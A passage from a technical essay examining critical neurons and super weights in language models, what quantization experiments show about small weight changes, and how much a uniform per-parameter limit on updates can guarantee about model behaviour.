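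A further experiment fits the same explanation. Qin and colleagues multiplied the seven critical neurons of Llama 3.3 70B by various factors instead of masking them:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Halving these neurons did not break the model, just as halving the super weight did not break Llama-7B. The model broke at a scaling factor somewhere between 0.5 and 0.3. Reversing the neurons' sign did much less harm than masking them. This makes sense if their main function is to give the vector a large length, because a reversed spike is as long as the original. Collapse in this model is therefore abrupt both in how many critical neurons change and in how far they change.

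### One weight or four neurons?

Removing a single weight, called its super weight, made Llama-7B produce gibberish, but no single neuron can break Llama 3.2 1B. Qin and colleagues wrongly explain this difference by suggesting that the older Llama-7B result was milder, writing that perturbing single weights "only reduce accuracy".

A more likely reason is that the models differ. Yu and colleagues found one super weight in Llama-7B but six in Phi-3 mini, spread over three hidden dimensions. A model with several dominant spikes may keep working after losing any one of them, unlike a model that depends on a single spike. Qin and colleagues didn't test Llama-7B or the other models that collapsed after losing one weight, so the results can't be compared directly.

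Whether a test finds a single point of failure also depends on whether it removes weights, outputs or intermediate numbers. The four super weights in Llama 3.2 1B all lie in the same column of the down-projection, so they all multiply intermediate number 1417, and each contributes to a different output. Setting that intermediate number to zero would cancel all four contributions. A study that masks only outputs could therefore miss this single point of failure, which lies one step earlier.

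Qin and colleagues also masked the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the gate-projections and up-projections of Llama 3.2 1B, which feed the intermediate numbers, and perplexity rose only to 307. They conclude that these components contain no catastrophic neurons, but their ranking probably left out the gate and up neurons for number 1417. Masking either one would set that number to zero, which should do about as much harm as removing the four weights.

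The random tests also leave open the possibility that this model has a few critical neurons. Masking 1,000 random up-projection neurons gave an average perplexity of 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. Some draws must have done far more damage than others, a pattern that a few critical neurons would produce.

### Which rankings find the critical parameters?

Nobody can test every group of neurons, so a search depends on how well it ranks them. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues compared their ranking with two simpler ones, based on the size of each neuron's activations and the size of its gradients. With either simpler ranking, masking up to 1,000 neurons did far less damage than masking the three to seven critical ones.

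The failure of the activation ranking is surprising, because if the critical neurons carry massive activations, they should be at the top of a list sorted by size. Averaging may explain this, since a value that is enormous on the first token and small elsewhere can have a modest average. But the noise score gives large activations much higher scores. A value of 2,600 that changes by 5% scores 130, while a value of 0.2 that doubles scores 0.2.

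The paper argues that its critical neurons are not just "scale outliers", because the collapse is the same with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. This result rules out rounding errors and numerical overflow as the cause, but it doesn't show that the neurons have ordinary activations, so they could still be the familiar outliers.

Gradients can be useful when combined with the weights. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, published in July 2026 by Datta, Liu and Chhabra, scores each weight by −θᵢgᵢ, the first-order estimate of how much removing it would raise the loss. Ranking by this score identified the 1,500 critical weights in Llama 3.2 3B, about 0.5 parts per million of the model. Ranking by gradient alone again failed to find a comparable set.

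The formula's score can identify a critical set of weights, but it can't predict the effect of removing the whole set. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight should lower the loss, yet masking the weights with the most negative scores also wrecked the models. The score is based on the slope of the loss at the current weight values, whereas removal sets many weights to zero at once.

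The team masked 8,000 weights in Qwen3 4B, about two parts per million, and asked it how much each person gets when Greg and his three siblings split $20. With the highest-scoring weights masked, the model repeated a single token endlessly. With the lowest-scoring ones masked, it wrote a fluent answer but left Greg out and divided by three. This is only one example, but it shows that removing a tiny set of weights can damage a model's reasoning while leaving its prose intact.

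Unlike the critical neurons, the critical weights found with *Weight-Adjusted Gradients* are concentrated in the last layer and vary by task. They vary because the method computes its gradients from examples of each task. The sizes of the two sets are also hard to compare, because one is counted in neurons and the other in individual weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, four neurons correspond to four rows of a down-projection, which contain 32,768 weights, compared with the 1,500 weights in the other set. Neither study tested whether a smaller set of individual weights would be enough.

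| How the search ranks candidates | What it found | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching spikes in activations | Single weights, or a few, that break a model | Also flags harmless weights |
| Size of weight | Little by itself | The two largest weights were harmless in five models |
| Size of gradient | No small critical set | Missed sets that other methods found |
| Size of activation | No small critical set in three large models | Missed groups of three to seven neurons |
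| Response to noise, then masking | Groups of 3 to 45 neurons in 21 models | Probably missed a critical intermediate number |
| Weight times gradient | About 1,500 weights in Llama 3.2 3B | Depends on the task |

### What can a search certify?

Once a search finds a critical set, anyone with the model's weights can easily confirm it by removing the set and looking at the output. Weak points confirmed this way are very common. They occur in dense models and mixtures of experts from several companies, at sizes from 0.5 billion parameters to the several hundred billion of DeepSeek-R1. All of these models have public weights, so the evidence doesn't cover the leading closed models.

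A search that finds no weak point establishes much less than one that does, because a different test may still find one. Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest down-projection weights from Llama 3.2 1B and saw no change, but a spike search can find four super weights in the same model. Gemma 3 12B barely changed when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, yet it collapsed when Datta, Liu and Chhabra masked up to two weights per million.

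More computing power wouldn't make it feasible to test every group of weights, because the number of groups grows too fast with group size. A model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs and 4 × 10³⁴ groups of four. A ranking makes the search feasible by ignoring almost all of these groups, but no ranking comes with a proof that the ignored groups are harmless.

Developers can use a list of sensitive weights to monitor those weights or keep them fixed during an update. But the list doesn't show that the remaining weights are safe to change, since weights that are harmless to change individually may be critical together. It also covers only the damage that the search measured, which in these studies was higher perplexity or lower test scores. Finding the weights that matter for refusing dangerous requests would require a search that measures refusals.

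## What does rounding every weight show about small changes?

Most of the experiments described so far removed a few parameters completely. A limit on updates would instead allow a small change to every parameter at once. Developers already make such changes when they compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Nearly every weight ends up slightly wrong, and the error has a known maximum. Quantization research therefore includes many experiments on bounded change, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

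### How far rounding moves a weight

Models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The simplest kind of quantization, round-to-nearest, spaces the available values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group, then moves every weight to the closest one. With N bits, the spacing (or step) is

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / (2^N − 1)

in the version that Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization*. As long as the grid covers the whole group, no weight moves by more than half a step. Within a group, rounding therefore obeys a uniform per-parameter bound with ε = Δ/2. Groups with a wider range have a larger ε.

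One outlier can widen the rounding step for its whole group. Suppose eight weights are rounded to a common variant of the 4-bit grid that runs from −7 to 7 steps, so the step is the largest magnitude in the group divided by 7. Seven of the weights are the same in both columns below, and the eighth is either an ordinary 0.026 or an outlier of 0.700.

| Original weight | Rounded without an outlier (step 0.01) | Rounded with an outlier (step 0.1) |
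|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| −0.033 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 0.018 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −0.070 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| 0.041 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.009 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −0.053 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 0.026 or 0.700 | 0.03 | 0.7 |

The outlier makes the step ten times larger. Four of the seven ordinary weights become zero, and the largest error grows from 0.004 to 0.047. The outlier itself doesn't change, because it sets the end of the grid. Rounding experiments therefore mostly test errors in ordinary weights. A super weight that is the largest in its group would hardly change.

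Rounding weights in smaller blocks limits how many weights one outlier can affect. Llama-7B's average accuracy was 70.1% before rounding. When Yu and colleagues rounded its weights to 4 bits, accuracy fell to 69.6% with blocks of 64 weights and to 66.2% with blocks of 4,096.

### How much rounding can a model take?

Huang and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3 8B to different numbers of bits and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The third column of the table gives half a step as an absolute change, for a group whose weights run from −0.15 to 0.15. The last column gives results for GPTQ, a method that chooses values on the grid more carefully.

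| Bits | Half a step, as a share of the range | Half a step, for weights from −0.15 to 0.15 | Perplexity, round-to-nearest | Perplexity, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.0006 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.010 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 0.021 | 2,200 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.050 | 2,700,000 | 57,000 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes nearly every weight but does almost no harm. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest lowers the model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests from 68.6% to 61.5%. At 3 bits, accuracy falls to 35.6%, about what guessing would give.

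The collapse is much more abrupt than the change in the weights. Going from 4 bits to 3 only about doubles the largest change that rounding can make to a weight. If the loss grew with the square of that change, as the curvature formula predicts near a minimum, perplexity at 3 bits would be about 31. The measured perplexity is 70 times higher. Removing critical neurons one at a time also caused moderate damage up to a point, then sudden failure.

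That point depends on how the weights are rounded. When Huang and colleagues gave each group of 128 weights its own grid, perplexity at 3 bits was 27.9 instead of 2,200. *any4* (2025) reports 17.1 for the same model at 3 bits. Its GPTQ figures match those Huang and colleagues got with groups of 128, so it probably used small groups too.

The amount of rounding a model tolerates also varies between models, even within one family. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit round-to-nearest raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B from 9.71 to 12.0, but that of Qwen3-32B from 7.61 to 38.5. In Meta's older OPT family, 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of the 66-billion-parameter model from 9.34 to 110, while the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters stayed below 11. A value of ε that one model tolerates could therefore badly damage another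 in the same family.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that newer models are more fragile because more thorough training leaves less redundancy in their weights. Their main evidence is a 3-bit comparison using groups of 128 weights, in which perplexity on web text rose from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base. But they also report only 14.4 for the Qwen model without groups. Grouping should reduce the damage, so one of these figures may be mislabelled. If 14.4 is the right figure for the comparison, most of the difference between the two models disappears.

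### How GPTQ makes errors cancel

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues introduced GPTQ in a 2022 paper, *GPTQ*. Round-to-nearest treats every weight separately. But a layer adds up the products of many weights and inputs, so the errors in different weights can reinforce or cancel each other. GPTQ takes a row of weights w and a sample of inputs X, and looks for rounded weights ŵ that keep the row's output close to the original. In other words, it tries to minimise

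‖ŵX − wX‖²

Suppose two weights are both 0.04, the rounding step is 0.1, and their inputs nearly always have the same value x. Round-to-nearest sets both weights to 0, so their combined output falls from 0.08x to 0. GPTQ sets the first weight to 0 but adds the missing 0.04 to the second weight before rounding it. The second weight is now 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. The output becomes 0.1x, which is off by 0.02x instead of 0.08x.

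For a whole row, GPTQ uses the curvature of the squared error. Its Hessian is H = 2XXᵀ, and the entries off the diagonal are large for inputs that tend to rise and fall together. If rounding weight q changes it by e, GPTQ shifts the weights it hasn't yet rounded by

δ = e · (H⁻¹)_:q / (H⁻¹)_qq

where (H⁻¹)_:q is column q of the inverse. If the inputs are unrelated, the shifts are zero and GPTQ gives the same result as round-to-nearest. Frantar and colleagues estimated H from 128 passages of web text, and GPTQ processed a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one GPU.

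OPT-175B has a perplexity of 8.34 before its weights are rounded. Round-to-nearest raises it to 10.54 at 4 bits and 7,300 at 3 bits. GPTQ, using the same grids, raises it to 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

GPTQ gets these results by moving some weights further than round-to-nearest, which moves each weight as little as possible on a given grid. In the example, GPTQ moved the second weight by 0.06, which is more than half a step. The largest change to any weight is therefore a poor guide to the damage. At 3 bits, OPT-175B works after GPTQ but not after round-to-nearest, even though GPTQ makes larger changes.

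There is also a proof of how large GPTQ's errors can get. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, showed that GPTQ is equivalent to a known algorithm for finding a nearby point on a lattice. If all the weights in a row have the same step s, and none runs past the end of the grid, the row's squared output error is at most

(s²/4) · Σⱼ Dⱼ

With the inputs in a fixed order, Dⱼ is the squared length of the part of input j that isn't a linear combination of the earlier inputs. For two inputs of length 1 with a correlation of 0.9, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the limit is 1.19 · s²/4. Round-to-nearest can exceed this limit. If it moves both weights half a step in the same direction, the squared error is (1 + 1 + 2 · 0.9) · s²/4, or 3.8 · s²/4.

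The theorem's guarantee covers every rounding GPTQ could produce for a layer, but it applies only to the layer's output on the sample of inputs. A small error in that output doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the text the whole model generates.

### Rounding up or down

The choice of rounding can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Up or Down?*, Nagel and colleagues (2020) rounded only the first layer of ResNet-18, a small image classifier that is normally about 70% accurate, to 4 bits. Round-to-nearest gave about 52% accuracy. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. They also tried 100 random roundings that favored the nearer value for each weight, and the best reached about 63%.

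All of these versions used the same grid, yet they ranged from useless to much better than round-to-nearest. Rounding everything up and random rounding can both move a weight by nearly a full step, compared with at most half a step for round-to-nearest. The main difference between them is that rounding everything up gives all the errors the same sign, so they reinforce each other.

Nagel and colleagues used this finding to develop AdaRound, a method that learns whether to round each weight up or down. In the comparison by Frantar and colleagues, ResNet-18 rounded with AdaRound had 69.3% accuracy with 4-bit weights and 68.4% with 3-bit weights, compared with 69.8% for the original model.

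AdaRound was too slow for large language models, but newer versions are practical. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes one that does about as well as GPTQ on OPT models at 4 and 3 bits. Combining it with GPTQ lowered 3-bit perplexity by a further 0.43 for Llama-7B and 0.99 for Llama 2 7B.

### Which weights deserve more precision?

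Another way to reduce the damage is to leave a few important weights unrounded. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT models to 3 bits in groups of 128 but kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that multiply one input. They compared keeping the channels with the largest inputs, the channels with the largest weights, and randomly chosen channels. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

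| Model | Original | Everything rounded | 1% kept, largest inputs | 1% kept, largest weights | 1% kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT 13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Leaving the channels with the largest inputs unrounded undid most of the damage, and even 0.1% of channels brought OPT 13B's perplexity down to 10.51. Choosing the channels with the largest weights was hardly better than choosing at random. This is consistent with how a layer works, since an error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the input it multiplies. The results are also evidence that sensitivity to small changes is uneven, which removal experiments couldn't establish.

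Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by rescaling. It multiplies an important channel's weights by a factor s and divides the corresponding input by s, which leaves the product unchanged. Rounding then adds an error of about the same size as before, but the smaller input reduces its effect. With s = 2 for the top 1% of channels, OPT 6.7B's perplexity fell from 23.54 to 11.92. With s = 4, perplexity was slightly higher, at 12.36, because the enlarged weights widened the rounding step in about a fifth of the groups. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12, although AWQ's designers weren't looking for super weights.

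Other methods score individual weights. In the method that GPTQ developed from, the cost of rounding weight q is proportional to

(quant(w_q) − w_q)² / (H⁻¹)_qq

where quant(w_q) is the nearest grid value. This cost is low when the weight already lies near a grid value, or when the other weights can compensate for the error. SpQR, a method published in 2024, uses a score of this kind to decide which weights to store at higher precision. SqueezeLLM, from the same year, estimates curvature from squared gradients and keeps the top 0.05% of values at 16 bits. According to Yu and colleagues, that 0.05% always includes the super weights. *WINDQuant* (2026) multiplies each weight's size by the scale of its input and keeps the top 2–3% at 8 bits.

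When activations need rounding too, LLM.int8() protects the outlier dimensions by splitting each matrix multiplication in two. It uses 16-bit arithmetic for those dimensions and 8-bit for the rest, then adds the results. In the 2026 survey of maximum activations, Chen and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding tended to distort activations more in models with larger maxima.

Yu and colleagues protected even less, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits but keeping the massive activation at 16 bits. They removed it before computing the grid, so it didn't increase the step for the other values. Llama-7B's perplexity rose from 5.68 to 5.83 with everything rounded, but only to 5.74 with the massive activation protected. SmoothQuant, which rescales every dimension, gave 5.71. In other models, protecting the massive activation undid 76% of the damage (OLMo 7B), 14% (Mistral 7B), and 9% (Llama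 2 7B).

For 4-bit weights, the team cut all the outliers down to a maximum size, rounded everything, and then restored the super weight to its original value. With large blocks, accuracy fell less than it did under ordinary rounding. But cutting down the outliers also narrows the rounding step for every other weight, and restoring the super weight prevents a large change to it. So the result doesn't show that a super weight is unusually sensitive to a change of half a step.

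### Rotating the outliers away

Some of the difficulty comes from the coordinates in which a model happens to store its numbers. If R is a rotation, then

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

A developer can therefore store WRᵀ instead of W and feed it Rx instead of x without changing the output. The same method works across the whole residual stream. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm works as before once the developer has multiplied RMSNorm's learned scales into the next matrix.

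An input x = (7, 0.4) and weights w = (0.5, 1) give an output of 3.5 + 0.4 = 3.9. Replacing each pair (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) rotates the axes by 45 degrees, with a reflection that makes no difference here. The input becomes (5.23, 4.67), which has no outlier, and the weights become (1.06, −0.35). The output is still 3.9. On the 4-bit grid from the first example, the original input needs a step of 1, so 0.4 rounds to 0 and the error is 0.4. The rotated input needs a step of only 0.75, and its error is 0.18.

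The effect is much stronger in many dimensions. In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can turn a single value of 2,600 into 4,096 values of about 41, since √4,096 is 64. QuaRot (2024) uses random rotations, and SpinQuant (2024) learns which rotations work best. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, rounding Llama 3 8B's weights and activations to 4 bits gave a perplexity of 4,300 with SmoothQuant but only 7.1 with SpinQuant.

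Rotation would also spread out a super weight. If Llama-7B's super weight is −1.9, a suitable rotation of the residual stream would turn it into a pattern of about ±0.03 across the 4,096 entries of its column. The model would compute exactly the same function and depend as much on the whole pattern as it did on the single weight, but removing any one of those entries would do little.

So the number of super weights in a model depends partly on its coordinates. This is a problem for the uniform bound, because a rotation changes what the bound allows. With ε = 0.03, Llama-7B's super weight could change by less than 2%. In the rotated version, an update with the same ε could cancel the entire pattern if it moved every entry in the right direction.

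### Current 4-bit formats

Recent hardware deals with outliers mainly by giving each very small group of numbers its own scale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare with integer formats in *INT v.s. FP*. MXFP4 uses groups of 32, and each scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and a more precise scale.

Both formats space their values unevenly, so within a block they allow large weights to change more than small ones, unlike a uniform bound. Before scaling, the available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest weight in a block corresponds to 6, rounding can change a weight that falls between 4 and 6 by up to 1, or a sixth of the largest weight, but it can change a weight near zero by only 0.25, or a twenty-fourth.

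Mengzhao Chen's team measured the ratio of the largest value in a group to the typical (root-mean-square) value, using weights, activations and gradients from Llama 3.1 8B. When a whole channel shared one scale, the median ratio was 6.2 and the highest was 60. Rotating 32 values at a time reduced these to 4.2 and 13. In blocks of 16, the median was 2.2 even without rotation. Small blocks therefore remove much of the unevenness that rotation removes.

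The team also tested 12 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Without rotation, NVFP4 stayed closer to the original model than an evenly spaced 4-bit format on all 12. After rotation, the evenly spaced format stayed closer on all 12. This suggests that uneven spacing helps mainly because of outliers.

Formats like NVFP4 rarely cut off large weights, so they usually meet one of the conditions for the error bound on GPTQ. But Jiale Chen's team proved that bound for evenly spaced values, and NVFP4's values are unevenly spaced, so such formats would need their own analysis.

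### Why a training update isn't like rounding

Rounding errors depend on where each weight happens to lie between two grid values, not on how the change affects the output, so across thousands of weights they partly cancel. A training update moves many weights so that their effects add up to a particular change in the output. Two sets of weight changes with the same maximum size per weight can therefore have very different effects, and the worst update within that limit may be far more harmful than rounding.

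GPTQ and AdaRound show how much can depend on how the changes are chosen. Both choose them to preserve the model's outputs, and both do much better than round-to-nearest even though they move some weights further. Someone could use the same curvature information to choose changes that do as much harm as possible.

Rounding is better at showing that a limit on weight changes is too loose than that it is tight enough. Llama 3 8B collapsed after 3-bit rounding, so a limit that lets every weight change by up to ε allows at least one broken model if ε is as large as the biggest half-step in that experiment. Rounding to 8 bits worked well, but it tested only one of the many models that a much tighter limit allows.

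The rounding experiments mostly measured perplexity and accuracy, so they also provide little evidence about less obvious changes in behaviour. Frantar and colleagues called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, especially bias. Mengzhao Chen's team compared the models' next-token probabilities instead of their accuracy, reasoning that accuracy can hide large changes in behaviour, but they used only Wikipedia text.

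## What does the same limit on every parameter guarantee?

A uniform per-parameter bound allows any combination of changes that moves no weight by more than ε. A guarantee must therefore cover the most harmful combination, however unlikely it is. For small ε, a short calculation shows how much harm that combination can do.

### The largest change inside the box

Let Q be any quantity that a developer cares about, such as the loss on some text or the log-probability of a particular answer. Let gᵢ = ∂Q/∂θᵢ be its gradient at the reference model, and let Δᵢ be the change in weight i. For small changes,

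Q(θ⁰ + Δ) − Q(θ⁰) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ

Each term involves only one weight, so we can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is Δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is Δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|, so

largest first-order change = ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

If three weights have gradients of 3, −1 and 0.5, and each can change by at most 0.01, the worst update is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). It raises Q by 0.045, and the opposite update lowers Q by the same amount.

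Every weight adds to this sum, including the insensitive ones. Suppose the gradient vector has length 1. If one weight accounts for all of it, the largest change is ε. If seven billion weights share it equally, each has a gradient of only 0.000012, but the largest change is about 84,000ε. For a gradient of a given length, uneven sensitivity therefore makes the uniform bound more effective. The bound is weak mainly because so many weights can move together.

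The second-order term adds ½ Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ, where H is the Hessian of Q. Since no Δᵢ exceeds ε, the total change is roughly at most

ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| + ½ε² · Σᵢⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|

Replacing each |Hᵢⱼ| with its largest value anywhere in the box makes this a strict guarantee, but nobody can compute those values for a large model. Making ε ten times smaller divides the first term by 10 and the second by 100.

### One output of one layer

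For a single output of a linear layer, y = Σₖ wₖxₖ, the derivative with respect to wₖ is the input xₖ. The first-order formula is then exact:

largest change in y = ε · Σₖ |xₖ|

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to classifiers in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. They show that changing each weight in the last layer by at most ε can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most 2ε · Σₖ |xₖ|. The bound has a factor of two because one score can rise while the other falls.

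The formula doesn't include the weights' values. In Llama-7B's down-projection, the super weight shares its column with 4,095 other weights, and all 4,096 multiply the same intermediate number. Changing any one of them by 0.001 therefore changes the output it contributes to by the same amount. The super weight's unusual size matters when someone removes it, because removal takes away the whole product of the weight and the intermediate number.

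The effect on the loss also depends on how much later layers rely on each output. But all the weights in a row feed the same output, so only their inputs differ. Subramanian and colleagues point out that if one input is 1,000 times the typical size, the gradient of its weight is 1,000 times the typical gradient. The curvature for that weight is a million times larger, since it grows with the square of the input.

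An illustrative example shows how much difference one such weight makes. Each output of Llama-7B's down-projection is a sum of 11,008 products. Suppose that on some token 11,007 of the inputs have size 0.1 and one has size 500, and that ε is 0.001. The largest possible change in the output is

0.001 × (11,007 × 0.1 + 500) ≈ 1.6

The weight on the large input contributes 0.5 to the worst case of 1.6, and the other 11,007 weights contribute 1.1. Freezing the sensitive weight therefore reduces the worst case only to 1.1, even though that weight is 5,000 times as sensitive as any other in the row. If a worst case of 1.6 was acceptable before, ε can now rise only from 0.001 to 0.00145, a gain of about 45%.

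Random changes give a very different result. If each weight moves independently, with every value between −ε and ε equally likely, its change has a standard deviation of ε/√3. Independent variations add as squares, so the typical change in the output is

(ε/√3) · √(Σₖ xₖ²)

| | All weights free | Sensitive weight frozen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.45-fold |
| Typical random change | 0.289 | 0.0061 | 48-fold |

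The large input makes up 31% of the sum of sizes but 99.96% of the sum of squares. Under random changes, the 11,007 small contributions mostly cancel, so the large input determines almost the whole result. In the worst case, the small contributions all have the same sign and add up to 1.1, about 180 times their typical total under random changes. Random changes will practically never produce this case, but a process that chooses each change for its effect on the output could come much closer to it.

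Freezing or protecting a few outlier weights works well against nearly random changes, as the rounding experiments showed. It is much less effective against an adversary or against a training process that moves many weights towards a common goal.

The cross terms in the Hessian matter for the same reason. Suppose Q depends on y with curvature c, so that the second-order change is ½c(Δy)², which is 1.28c in the worst case. Adding up only the diagonal of the Hessian, which treats every weight as if it changed alone, gives 0.125c, about a tenth of that. With the sensitive weight frozen, the diagonal underestimates the second-order change by a factor of 11,007.

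The most harmful update for one token matches the signs of that token's inputs, so it is not the most harmful for every token. On another token whose small inputs have the same sizes but unrelated signs, the same changes to the 11,007 weights would typically add up to about 0.01 instead of 1.1. To alter a model's behaviour on many prompts, an update has to push in the same direction on most of them. The general formula accounts for this if Q is an average over prompts, because gradients with opposite signs cancel before the formula takes absolute values.

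### Does collapse from one weight refute the uniform bound?

Setting one weight to zero can wreck Llama-7B, but applying the same limit of ε on the total change to each weight prevents this for any weight with a magnitude larger than ε. The largest weights that Subramanian and colleagues found in OLMo-1B have a magnitude of about 0.83. With ε = 0.01, such a weight can change by only 1.2%.

A uniform bound is strictest, relative to a weight's size, for the largest weights. The large weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked in OLMo-1B averaged 0.206 in magnitude, about 58 times the average of their neighbours in the matrix, which puts the neighbours at roughly 0.0035. If each weight can change by at most 0.01, a weight of 0.206 stays within 5% of its original value, but a weight of 0.0035 can fall to zero or reverse its sign and nearly double in size. The bound therefore rules out the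 well-known failure caused by removing a large weight, but it still allows most of the small weights to be replaced.

A model can collapse without having any weights removed. Subramanian and colleagues also trained between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's largest weights while keeping the others fixed. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from about 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing, and perplexity on held-out text rose sharply. The trained weights had changed by 8% on average and by 31% at most. Any ε large enough to allow those changes therefore can't guarantee that the model still works.

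This is stronger evidence against loose uniform bounds than the removal experiments are, because many weights moved at once and none had to reach zero. It doesn't settle what happens under a tight bound, because an 8% change to a weight of 0.206 is about 0.017, which would exceed a limit of 0.01.

A limit on each step doesn't by itself prevent a weight from being removed, because steps in the same direction add up. A weight of 0.83 can reach zero in 8,300 steps of 0.0001, which would take almost five years at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours. With a limit of 0.01 per update, it would take 83 updates, or about 17 days.

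Updates that respond to a persistent feature of the training data or the reward could keep pushing a weight in one direction like this. A total limit of 0.01 would stop the weight at 0.82.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a total limit in this sense. They compute a box once, and if an update takes the model outside it, they move the model back to the nearest point inside. Their guarantee therefore holds after any number of updates. In one version, they centre a new box on the latest model to give later updates more room, and recompute the limits using stored examples from the earlier tasks. A developer who recentred a uniform box without any such check would lose the protection against accumulated drift.

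### Why guarantees weaken with depth

The formula for one layer limits how far that layer's output can move, but guaranteeing anything about the model's text requires tracking the change through all the later layers.

Tsai and colleagues do this for simple feed-forward classifiers, which have no attention, residual stream or normalisation. If every weight in one layer changes by at most ε, each of its outputs moves by at most ε · Σₖ |xₖ|. The next layer can then enlarge the biggest of these changes by at most its largest row sum, which is the largest total of absolute weights in any row. Calling the row sums of the later layers r₁, r₂ and so on, the limit is

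ε · Σₖ |xₖ| · r₁ · r₂ · … · r_m · D

Here D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

These factors are large in a wide network. A row of 4,096 weights of size 0.02 has a row sum of about 82, and ten such layers multiply the limit by about 10¹⁹. If the weights' signs are unrelated to the signs of the incoming changes, each layer typically enlarges a change by a factor of only 1.3, and ten layers enlarge it by a factor of about 12.

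The product combines the worst case at every layer, so it is too large when no single change could be the worst case for all of them. For example, suppose each layer turns a pair of numbers (u, v) into (u + v, u − v). If u and v can each be off by 0.1, each output can be off by 0.2, so one layer doubles the largest error. Multiplying layer by layer gives a factor of four for two layers. But the second layer's outputs are (u + v) + (u − v) = 2u and (u + v) − (u − v) = 2v, so the true factor is two. After 20 layers, the true factor is 1,024, while the layer-by-layer limit is 1,048,576.

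Transformers have the same problem. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026), which studies transformers that decode signals, derives a limit for each weight matrix. The gradient for a weight in the output layer is again the activation that the weight multiplies, and the limit on that activation's size is a product of limits on the input and on several earlier weight matrices.

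Even if a block never enlarges a change to its input, adding its output to the residual stream can double the change, because the original change and the resulting change in the block's output may point the same way. Doubling at each of the 64 blocks of Llama 2 7B would multiply the original change by about 2 × 10¹⁹.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tested whether a transformer could be trained to have a small guaranteed sensitivity. A Lipschitz bound of K means the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. Standard attention has no such bound that holds for all inputs, so the team modified it. They also removed the normalisation layers, reduced each block's contribution to the residual stream, and capped how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They trained models with 145 million parameters and measured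 accuracy as the share of next tokens predicted correctly on web text.

| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model, no cap | None | 39.4% |

The model with a useful bound was much worse at predicting text than the ordinary model. Another model matched the ordinary one after training on four times as much data, but its bound was too large to guarantee anything.

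These bounds describe changes to the input, but they also affect guarantees about weights. Newhouse and colleagues explain that changing a weight in an early layer changes the input to all the later layers, so a limit on sensitivity to that weight depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their input.

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is almost certainly much higher than the model's real sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. They calculated the bound by multiplying and adding the limits for each part of the network. They note that tighter methods exist, though finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard.

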